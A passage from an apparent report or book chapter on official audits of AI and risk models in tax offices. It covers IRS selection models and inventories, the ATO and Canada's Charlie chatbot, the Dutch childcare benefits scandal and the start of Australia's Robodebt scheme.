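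Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in practice means the IRS must examine some EITC returns for research. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the agency to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax. The builder in the example costs the government five times as much as the woman with the nephew. Anyone who wants to examine the woman before the builder has to argue that a dollar of wrongly paid credit matters more than a dollar of hidden income, or that her case is cheap enough to justify the choice. Simulations can show what each policy would cost and whom it would affect, but they cannot settle that argument.

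### What the researchers needed from the government

Outsiders had suspected a racial gap before. In 2019 Kim Bloomquist compared counties' estimated examination rates and found that the ten counties with the highest rates were predominantly Black, while the ten with the lowest were not. County figures could not show whether the IRS examined Black residents more than their neighbours, or what criteria its software used.

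A 2021 presidential order on racial equity inspired the later study, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. The researchers worked with the Treasury, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, and had co-authors there and at the IRS. They could analyse individual tax returns, the results of examinations and the random research sample. Treasury economists handled the names and addresses and gave the rest of the team anonymised results. The IRS also shared confidential details of how it selects returns.

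In exchange for access to the tax records, the researchers accepted limits on what they could publish. The Treasury reviewed their results for confidential information, and they could not reveal which characteristics of a return led the IRS to select it, so readers cannot check the agency's model. Legal and institutional barriers also kept the researchers from linking the tax records to the race that people had reported to the Census Bureau, which would have made much of the estimation unnecessary. An outsider would need the government's permission to use the same records to measure the gap in the same way for a year after 2018.

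## Official audits of AI in American, Australian and Canadian tax offices

Public auditors can get access to a tax office's records more easily than the researchers who estimated the racial gap in IRS examinations, because their job is to inspect them. In 2025 and 2026, auditors in the United States, Australia and Canada reported on tax offices that use AI. The American and Australian auditors mostly checked documents, such as lists of AI systems and impact assessments. The Canadian auditors asked a chatbot six tax questions, and it answered two correctly.

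### The rules for high-impact AI

American auditors take many of their criteria from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced an earlier memorandum on agencies' use of AI. The new memorandum's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. For such AI, an agency must write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data quality and potential effects, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, and they must safely stop using any AI function that does not meet them.

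The IRS updated its policy in February 2026 to meet these requirements. Its definition of high-impact, as quoted in Money, includes AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit". If the electrician filed in the United States, the risk model that selected her return would be high-impact, even though an examiner opened the file.

The duty to stop has exceptions. The IRS policy mentions waivers, and it lets a senior official certify a pilot project to run without one or more of the minimum practices. Other officials can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, although the senior official can overrule them. An auditor who finds a system without an impact assessment has to check whether any of these exceptions applies before concluding that the agency should have switched it off.

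### How many uses of AI the IRS has

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. A use is an application of AI to a particular business need, so it may involve several models. The uses range from chatbots to software that reads paper tax forms. The 126 active uses include 77 that were still in development. The IRS intended 43 of the 126 to find fraud or other non-compliance, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of these compliance systems score a case or recommend it for examination or investigation, and an official then decides what to do.

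The rise from 10 to 126 exaggerates how quickly the IRS adopted AI. GAO found 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 but did not appear in the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later, so the true number in 2022 was probably over 50. The rules on what to list also changed. In 2023 agencies had to include every model that used regression, a basic statistical method, but in 2024 they did not have to. Much of the growth was still real, because the IRS started 84 of the 126 uses in the three years to June 2025.

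The public inventory published by the Treasury, which the IRS belongs to, covers the whole department but leaves out uses an agency considers sensitive and some research projects. Of the 126 uses in June 2025, 65 fell into these categories. The Treasury's latest public inventory has 129 uses, including 61 at the IRS, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. ExecutiveGov reports that the internal inventory had reached 225 by December 2025.

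| Date | IRS internal inventory | IRS uses in the public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | None yet | 10 |
| December 2024 | 107 | 49 |
| June 2025 | 126 | None published |
| December 2025 | 225 | 61 (published in early 2026) |

The last two internal figures may not be strictly comparable, because GAO counted only active uses, whereas the 225 may include systems the IRS has paused or retired. But GAO's count was nine months old when GAO published it, and the inventory had grown a good deal by then.

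### What was wrong with the inventory

GAO checked whether each entry was complete and looked for systems that had no entry. It found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit to the agency, and nearly a tenth had no listed status or stage of development.

One entry covered a model that the IRS first developed to help choose returns for research examinations. Two other units had since begun using it to select returns they suspected of non-compliance. The IRS said a single entry was enough because all three had a similar goal. GAO disagreed, since the units deal with different groups of taxpayers and the risks may differ. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works well on one group may work badly on another, and someone who read the single entry would not know that the model needed testing on each group.

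More importantly, the inventory omitted several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. The officials responsible knew about the agency's rules for AI but did not realise that the rules covered contractors' tools. They also worried about revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive tools. The investigators said they planned to add seven uses.

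In another case, the IRS had hired the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they were unaware that its service included AI. Similar cases may remain undiscovered because about 80 per cent of the listed uses involve contractors and the IRS had not examined thousands of contract documents. A keyword search would find some of these cases, but contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it.

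Staff cuts made the inventory harder to maintain. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or as part of their job. They made up about a tenth of the unit. The team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries. It also began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, partly because it considered these enough to meet OMB's requirements on time. This comes close to decoupling, because an agency can meet a reporting rule this way while learning very little about its own systems.

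The cuts could also make the models worse. Officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the IRS will examine fewer returns and so have less data to train and update its models. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because it might have no staff to examine them.

GAO made eight recommendations to the IRS, including planning how to fill gaps in AI skills and searching existing contracts for AI. The IRS agreed with all eight. In April 2026, GAO listed them all as open and expected a formal update from the IRS that autumn. In September, the Treasury's inspector general for tax still cited GAO's findings about the inventory as open, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*.

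### Five models that help choose cases

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has audited individual uses of AI more closely. Its report *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* is dated 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It covers five high-impact uses already in operation that helped the IRS decide which cases to work on.

Two of the five had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance older than M-25-21, ExecutiveGov reports. The deadline for adopting M-25-21's rules had passed in April, but managers in the research and analytics unit said that, as of July, they were still waiting for the Treasury's guidance on how to apply them.

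The inspector general recommended that the IRS complete assessments that meet the memorandum's requirements. The agency agreed and promised to finish them by November 2026 for all high-impact uses in operation. In early October, it was still too soon to tell whether the IRS would keep that promise. The schedule also meant that the IRS intended to keep these systems running for about seven months after the memorandum's deadline while it completed the assessments. Press accounts of the report mention no waiver and no recommendation to stop using the systems. If there was no waiver, the duty to switch off non-compliant AI had little practical effect.

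The inspector general also asked how the IRS had tested the data behind the five models. Program managers and data scientists said their teams had checked the data and found it suitable. But FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that only one of the five had records of the testing. Without records, neither an auditor nor the next data scientist to work on a model can tell whether the team tested the data well, badly or not at all.

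Those records were particularly important because all five models took data from the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, and the IRS warns users on the warehouse's internal web page not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. Choosing which cases staff work on seems to be such a decision. The data may still have been good enough for that purpose, but somebody needed to show that it was. The IRS told the inspector general that it had introduced standard procedures for evaluating data quality on 13 July.

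### Learning from finished examinations

An earlier TIGTA audit of the results of the IRS's selection models, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), found that a high percentage of examinations ended with no change to the tax, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Examinations that end this way take staff time and taxpayers' effort but raise no money.

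TIGTA recommended that the IRS use the results of examinations to monitor and refine its AI models. Its recommendations were still open in January 2026. The IRS would have to be careful about which results it used. If a model rarely selects restaurants, the IRS examines few of them, and the results used to retrain the model will contain little evidence that restaurants hide income, even if many do. The agency's random research examinations help reduce this problem.

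If the IRS records cases where the taxpayer never replies as errors found, a model trained on the results will partly learn to select people who don't answer letters. The IRS has also been trying to correct the racial disparity in examinations. Another audit, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, found that the agency had developed and tested two new selection models but did not yet have results from these efforts.

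### Missing ethics assessments in Australia

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) for the first of a new series of audits on how government bodies govern AI. In its 2025 report, the ANAO judged the ATO's arrangements "partly effective" in all three areas it examined: governing AI, designing and deploying the ATO's own models, and monitoring the results.

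The ATO had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024 and had approved eight publicly available generative AI tools for staff to use. Its data ethics framework required an assessment of each model, but in August 2024, 74 per cent of the models, or about 32 of the 43, lacked a completed assessment. ANAO concluded that this limited the ATO's ability to show that its AI followed ethical principles. ANAO did not conclude that those models were unfair, and it could not tell from the missing assessments whether they were.

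The auditors looked more closely at 14 models that the ATO had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. Teams had mostly defined the problem that each model should solve and who was responsible for what. But they tested their models and judged the suitability of data in different ways, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone monitored the models' performance after launch. The ATO had assessed two potential biases in its models for work-related expenses, but the auditors found little evidence that it had considered whether the data suited the purpose.

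The ANAO made seven recommendations, and the ATO agreed to all of them. They include completing the ethics assessments, setting clear responsibility for each model, and writing procedures for design, testing and deployment. The ATO began making changes during the audit. It set up a committee on data and analytics in September 2024 and made its chief data officer accountable for AI that November. It planned to finish an AI policy by December 2025 and to introduce regular monitoring across the organisation by December 2026. On that timetable, a model launched in July 2023 could run for more than three years before regular monitoring began.

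In the report's foreword, Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh says that her office will concentrate on governance while it develops the skills for more technical audits. Testing how AI tools work in practice will require investment in "knowledge, methodology and skills". Her office therefore chose documents over technical tests because it could not yet do many of the tests, not because it thought documents were better evidence.

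### Six questions for a Canadian chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) introduced a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020 to help people with their taxes. During an audit of the agency's call centres, the office of Auditor General Karen Hogan asked Charlie six tax questions. It answered two accurately, and its replies tended to be brief and offer little context, according to the audit report as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, which adds that the agency had spent more than $18 million on Charlie since 2018–19.

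The auditors also tested the agency's human staff. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* describes 167 calls between February and May 2025 in which they asked agents general questions. Agents answered accurately 17 per cent of the time on individual taxes, 54 per cent on business taxes and 56 per cent on benefits.

When a member of parliament asked whether Charlie's score was a concern, Hogan replied that a 33 per cent success rate was better than people could expect if they phoned with general questions, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. That is true of questions about individual taxes but not of questions about benefits or business taxes. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited about 31 minutes on average, longer than Charlie took to answer.

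Six questions are too few to measure Charlie's accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, two correct answers would be compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 78 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). With 33 correct answers out of 100, the range would have been about 24 to 43 per cent. The test is still useful because a tax authority's chatbot should be able to answer ordinary tax questions, and four failures out of six show that it needed more testing.

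The result also became outdated quickly. The version of Charlie that the auditors tested was rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so it did not write new answers as a generative model does. In October 2025 the agency told a parliamentary committee that by early November its generative chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Particle.news reports that the new version was about 90 per cent accurate in the agency's own tests before release. That figure needs an independent check, which would be cheap because anyone can question a public chatbot. The auditors should ask each question several times, since a generative model can answer the same question differently on different days.

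### What the IRS did not know about its chatbots

The IRS's inspector general reported in June 2026 on a chatbot service for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the agency had no measures of how well the service performed and did not check the accuracy of its statistics. One record showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three.

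The inspector general did examine some of the chatbot's output and identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the taxpayer had typed. The IRS began correcting these problems. But Bramwell does not say how many responses or questions the auditors checked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

At the end of an automated session, the IRS chatbot offered taxpayers a two-question survey and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service". When the inspector general asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. An auditor who checked only whether the survey existed would have missed this.

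The IRS agreed with all nine of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already carried out four. The others include checking the accuracy of its chat data. Accuracy matters because the agency's voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million a year earlier, according to GAO.

### What each kind of audit missed

The Canadian test showed that Charlie answered four questions wrongly. An inventory entry could not have revealed those errors, even if it had listed an approved purpose, a named owner and a completed impact assessment. The test did not show why the answers were wrong, but for the human agents, the auditors found part of the reason in the agency's records. Accuracy made up less than 9 per cent of an agent's performance score, so the agency gave its staff little reason to worry about wrong answers.

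Testing only the system can also miss mistakes in how people use it. The IRS gives staff at its walk-in centres a program that produces answers about tax law from their responses to a series of questions. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* describes 19 brief conversations in which staff gave incomplete or inaccurate answers because they did not go through the program's questions properly.

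The American and Australian document audits missed most of what taxpayers would want to know about a risk model, including how many honest people it selected and how many large errors it overlooked. A completed assessment would not have shown this either unless someone had tested the model properly and recorded the results. Both tax offices may now produce the missing documents and treat the problem as solved.

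Risk models are harder to test than chatbots because the auditor doesn't know the right answers for returns that nobody has examined. Random research examinations partly solve this problem. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an auditor has 1,000 randomly selected returns that have been examined, and 200 contain serious errors. The auditor hides the results, runs the model on all 1,000 returns and looks at the 50 with the highest scores. If 30 of those contain serious errors, the model is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for returns chosen at random. The auditor can then look at who filed the other 20 returns and which serious errors the model ranked near the bottom.

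This test requires access to confidential returns and staff who can run the model. It also requires a recent and large enough sample of the kind of taxpayer the model scores, which a tax office with a small budget may not have.

### Why auditors start with a list

The best argument for document audits is that an auditor cannot test a system without knowing that it exists, even if an empty box on a form seems trivial next to a wrong tax bill. GAO calls a complete inventory an important first step towards meeting the government's other requirements for AI. Someone choosing systems to test from the IRS's inventory in June 2025 could not have chosen any of the criminal investigators' tools, even though mistakes in a criminal case can do more harm than mistakes in a chatbot.

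An inventory can also prevent waste. Two IRS units built separate AI tools to find possible problems on the same tax form. Officials in one unit told GAO that they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other unit's tool sooner. The agency also had at least six uses of AI to extract data from paper forms, with tools from different vendors.

An auditor can work out whether a model helped if the office recorded how many errors its staff found before they had it. ANAO found that the ATO's ongoing reports on its work-related expenses models did not include such baselines. Testing those models today might show how accurate they are, but it would be hard to show whether they are better than what they replaced.

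An agency that has lost most of its AI governance team could reasonably keep a short entry for each minor tool and spend its remaining effort on systems that affect who faces an examination or a criminal case. Only 18 of the 126 uses GAO counted were compliance or fraud systems already in operation, so an auditor with the right staff and access could test them all.

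## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the audits that followed

The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned over it. The risk model often blamed for the scandal did discriminate against foreigners, but it was only one of the causes. The office's fraud teams also singled people out by nationality, and a strict repayment rule could cost a family its whole benefit over a small shortfall. An audit of the model could have found that it discriminated, but would probably have missed the repayment rule, which was not part of the model.

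### A benefit that parents receive in advance

Childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of what parents spend on registered childcare while they work or study. The share ranges from 33.3 per cent for high-income families to 96 per cent for some low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. The benefits office, a department of the tax office, awards the money, pays it out and claims back any excess.

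The benefits office pays parents before it checks their claims and works out the final amount. Parents apply based on very recent or future costs, and the office has eight weeks to pay them. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) notes in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that politicians chose this design knowing it relied on trust.

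One criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had wanted tougher enforcement since 2011, and this case led the benefits office to focus more on finding organised fraud.

### How the model chose applications

The benefits office began using its risk classification model in 2013. Developers trained it on past applications known to be correct or incorrect, and a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each indicator carried a number of points, and the total was converted to a score between 0 and 1.

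The software scored all applications every month, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores. The office also gave a slightly different account, in which staff checked nearly all applications scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores. A check could delay payment, and parents usually received a letter asking for evidence. The office's director told the data protection authority that the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

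Reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. If a reviewer had known that a family scored high because the nursery was far away, she could have checked the address and closed the file. Without that information, she knew only that the software had marked the family as suspect, and she might keep looking until she found something.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers were nine points apart, although the effect of that difference depends on how many points the other indicators carried. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. It treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so dual nationality was not an input, contrary to some press accounts.

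Nationality is legitimately relevant to eligibility for the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A Belgian who had registered with a Dutch municipality had the same right to the benefit as a Dutch citizen, yet the model treated her as a higher risk. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality this way was unnecessary and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty rejected this.

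The tax office says its model used the nationality indicator from 2013, but the records of the model's training go back only to March 2016. The model stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The reason was technical, so the indicator might have stayed if it had still predicted errors.

### Fraud teams and nationality lists

Other staff looked for organised fraud. In 2013 the tax office formed a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find people who arranged false claims for others, often by running a childcare business. A tip might come from the police or the local health service, and might concern a childminder with too many children or repeated logins to different parents' accounts from the same internet address.

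The investigators then used ordinary database queries to collect information about the parents involved, including their nationalities. From 2014, staff summarised the nationalities in tables because the office thought a shared nationality could be a sign of organised abuse. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

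In July 2013 the office also ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality. The data protection authority could not determine how long the counts continued because the official responsible had deleted the queries, citing privacy rules.

Investigators sometimes looked up the model's scores for parents already under suspicion. The tax office said it did not use the scores to choose which groups to investigate. Officials did most of this work with spreadsheets, so an auditor who tested only the model would have missed it.

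### How €100 could become €10,000

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,500 a year and the government covers 80 per cent. The family receives €10,000 in advance and owes the other €2,500 itself, but pays only €2,400. A proportionate rule would cover 80 per cent of the €12,400 actually spent, or €9,920, so the family would repay €80. The tax office could instead reclaim the whole €10,000 and stop all future payments. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

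This hurt poor families most because they received the largest benefits. If two families had the same childcare bill and the same missing €100, the one entitled to 96 per cent of the bill would have to repay €12,000, while the one entitled to 33.3 per cent would repay about €4,160.

A second rule made the debt harder to pay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. It then refused to let the parent repay in instalments. In the example, the all-or-nothing rule pushes the debt above €3,000.

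The tax office was also under pressure to recover money because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, according to Amnesty, which drew on the later parliamentary inquiry. Reclaiming €10,000 would cover the cost of an official's time many times over, while €80 would barely cover it.

The repayment demands began before the model came into use in 2013. Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 telling her to repay her childcare benefit going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The model therefore cannot have selected her.

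Removing the nationality indicator would have spared some foreigners extra checks, but it would not have helped a Dutch parent who was €100 short. A proportionate repayment rule would have kept small mistakes from ruining parents, though those the model wrongly selected would still have faced delays and suspicion. Without that rule, a more accurate model might have made things worse by finding more families with small shortfalls. This part of the scandal fits Mökander and Schroeder's concept of harms of success well, whereas the nationality indicator was a failure that an auditor could have found and corrected.

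### From a spreadsheet to a resignation

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax office kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities, according to the Dutch tax news site Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained after the office stopped childcare benefits for half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign descent. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated together and reported that the office might have used second nationality to decide whose benefits to stop.

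The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. It asked the tax office for an explanation, and in July the office replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that these answers had been wrong or incomplete.

The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported in August 2017 that the office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. In February 2018 the ombudsman began a second investigation, into the office's risk profiles, but abandoned it that December. The data protection authority obtained the documents that the tax office had sent the ombudsman for that investigation, which showed that the benefits system still contained second nationalities.

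Inspectors from the authority visited the benefits office in April 2019, questioned staff and looked at the system, where they saw one person recorded as both Dutch and Turkish. In January 2020 the system still held a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported three breaches of privacy law. The office had kept records of second nationalities that it did not need, and had used nationality both in the risk model and in the search for organised fraud. The authority also found these two uses discriminatory. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary for finance recalled that she had accepted the findings and left any penalty to the authority. The authority later fined the ministry. The publicity probably did more harm to the ministry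 than the fine, which only moved public money between government accounts.

Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in the same month. Its report, published in December 2020, concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The resignation was the most serious consequence for the government, and it followed parliament's inquiry, more than three years after the first tip reached the authority. The government also admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

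### Why nobody stopped it earlier

In 2016 and 2017 the ombudsman, the Netherlands Court of Audit and two advisory councils warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Their warnings concerned how the system worked for people who struggled with money. Those responsible took years to acknowledge how bad the problem was.

Investigators depended on a tax office that did not always tell them the truth. Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the data protection authority, said the office had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The office was also slow to answer. The authority requested information in July 2019 and eventually had to demand a reply by 20 September, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's internal memo *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek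 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. An auditor who relied on written answers might have accepted the office's false answer from 2017.

Checks inside the tax office were weak too. Nobody assessed the risks to human rights before the office started using the model, according to Amnesty International. Officials who reviewed applications could not see the reasons for a score, so they could not easily notice that foreigners were scoring higher. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, which made decisions hard to challenge.

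Some parents went to court. Amnesty cites a Council of State judgment from March 2017 as an example of repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros. But a judge who accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law had little left to decide, because a missing €100 was enough to put the office in the right. A judge hearing one family's appeal also cannot see that half the parents at a nursery have lost their benefit, or that nearly all of them have foreign roots.

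The Netherlands Court of Audit had examined risk models at the same tax office, but for a different purpose. Its June 2019 report, *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models*, covers two models for checking tax returns. The more successful one, a fairly simple model for VAT refunds, raised the proportion of returns in which the office found errors from 17 to 34 per cent.

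That was a real improvement, since twice as many checks found an error. The Court did not study childcare benefits, so missing the nationality indicator was not its fault. But its measure of success would have been a poor way to judge the childcare model. Under that measure, a parent who was €100 short would count as an error found, whether the office then reclaimed €80 or €10,000.

### A framework and nine algorithms

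The Netherlands Court of Audit published *Understanding algorithms* on 26 January 2021, eleven days after the government resigned. The report concluded that ministers needed to scrutinise complex automated systems more closely and recommended that the government take more account of citizens' questions. It also included a framework for auditing the ethics and technical quality of algorithms.

In a heading in its conclusions, the Netherlands Court of Audit describes predictive and prescriptive algorithms as having "limited impact on private citizens to date". That may have been true of most such systems, many of which were still in development, but parents whom the childcare model had selected would probably not have called its impact on them limited.

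The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms and published the results in May 2022 as *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*. The nine ranged from software that sends traffic fines to the right address to a system that partly automates decisions on housing benefit, which the childcare benefits office also pays. The Court used a risk analysis to choose them, according to its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The result therefore does not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms are deficient.

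The Court also warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank, which handles some Dutch benefits, stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Staff can also discriminate without a model, as the fraud teams did with a spreadsheet, though ministers may find it safest to switch a model off after a scandal.

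An audit of this kind might have exposed several faults in the childcare model while the office was still using it. An auditor would have had reason to question the nationality indicator, the missing training records and the scores shown to reviewers without reasons. The repayment rule would have been easier to miss, because it applied after the model had produced its score. To find it, an auditor could have compared the size of each family's mistake with the amount the office reclaimed. A few cases in which the office reclaimed €10,000 over a €100 mistake would have been enough to raise questions.

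### How much AI the government uses

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Seventy government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Most organisations had no more than three systems.

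The organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5 per cent of all the systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public algorithm register. The Court found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The count of systems depended on organisations recognising and reporting their own AI, and the IRS had trouble doing that with its contractors' tools.

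The data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). It said that government agencies were still widely using algorithms that discriminate.

### Recent checks on the tax office

The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, planned to examine algorithms at Customs and the police for the 2025 financial year. It also planned to look at how the tax office deals with misuse of the tax rules by small and medium-sized businesses. It found that the office had improved its policy on this misuse but still had to show that the improvements worked.

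As the preface to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) explains, the Court's yearly reviews of each ministry examine whether policies achieved the desired results, whether the ministry is well run and whether it handled money according to the rules. The reviews are not designed mainly to test algorithms.

The tax office also investigated whether it had treated people unequally in their income tax if they were listed in spreadsheets from a tool called RAM. Parliament asked it to consider selection by postcode, surname and internet address as well, and asked for someone outside the tax office to check the work. The government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, did so in January 2026. Its *RAM-analyse Belastingdienst* (2026) found that the project had needed better preparation and that its plan was only an outline. Parliament can use this review to judge how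 carefully the tax office searched for discrimination, but still has to rely on the tax office to establish whether there was any.

Courts have begun to examine the models. The District Court of The Hague ruled against a company that had challenged the use of a model to select it for a VAT examination. The court found that the model's use was lawful, with a sufficient legal basis and enough human oversight, and rejected the company's claim of discrimination, according to VATupdate's *Court upholds VAT assessments and lawfulness of risk selection model* (2026). Human oversight is useful only if the official can see why the model selected a case and can disagree with it. Officials reviewed the childcare applications too, but nobody told them why the model had chosen those families.

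People still disagree about whether to use such models at all. In May 2026 a commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration now describes some of its algorithms in public, but in October 2025 the impact assessment field was blank for one it classes as "impactful".

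### What changed for the parents

The government told parliament in November 2020 that it had ended all three breaches the data protection authority had identified (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021). Dutch courts and lawmakers have also moved away from the all-or-nothing repayment rule. That change matters more than ending the breaches to a parent who makes a small mistake, because it limits what she must repay, however the office came to notice her.

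After the inquiry, the state secretary for finance promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money, at least €570 million in total. Parents with larger losses could receive more. But the authorities involved did not cooperate well, politicians kept changing their demands, and the procedure was so complicated that some parents faced a wait of several years. These figures are five years old and do not show how many parents are still waiting.

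A flat payment is quicker than asking each family to prove its losses, and families that had spent years sending documents to the tax office had reason to prefer it. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for discrimination by the model. It wanted separate compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch. To identify them, the government would have to recalculate old scores without the nationality indicator and see who dropped out of the top 100. This may be impossible for applications before March 2016, because nobody documented how the office had trained the model.

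## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits. Many of them owed less than it claimed or nothing at all. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Robodebt was simpler than the Dutch risk model. It calculated debts by spreading a person's income evenly over the year, a method government lawyers had objected to before the scheme began. The scheme nevertheless continued after an official investigation and hundreds of rulings against its debts.

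### Dividing a year's income by 26

Many Australians who work while receiving benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office, whose own AI the national auditors later examined, had only yearly totals from employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that Robodebt divided each person's yearly total equally among the fortnights and compared this average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to explain. Anyone who failed to disprove the average received a debt.

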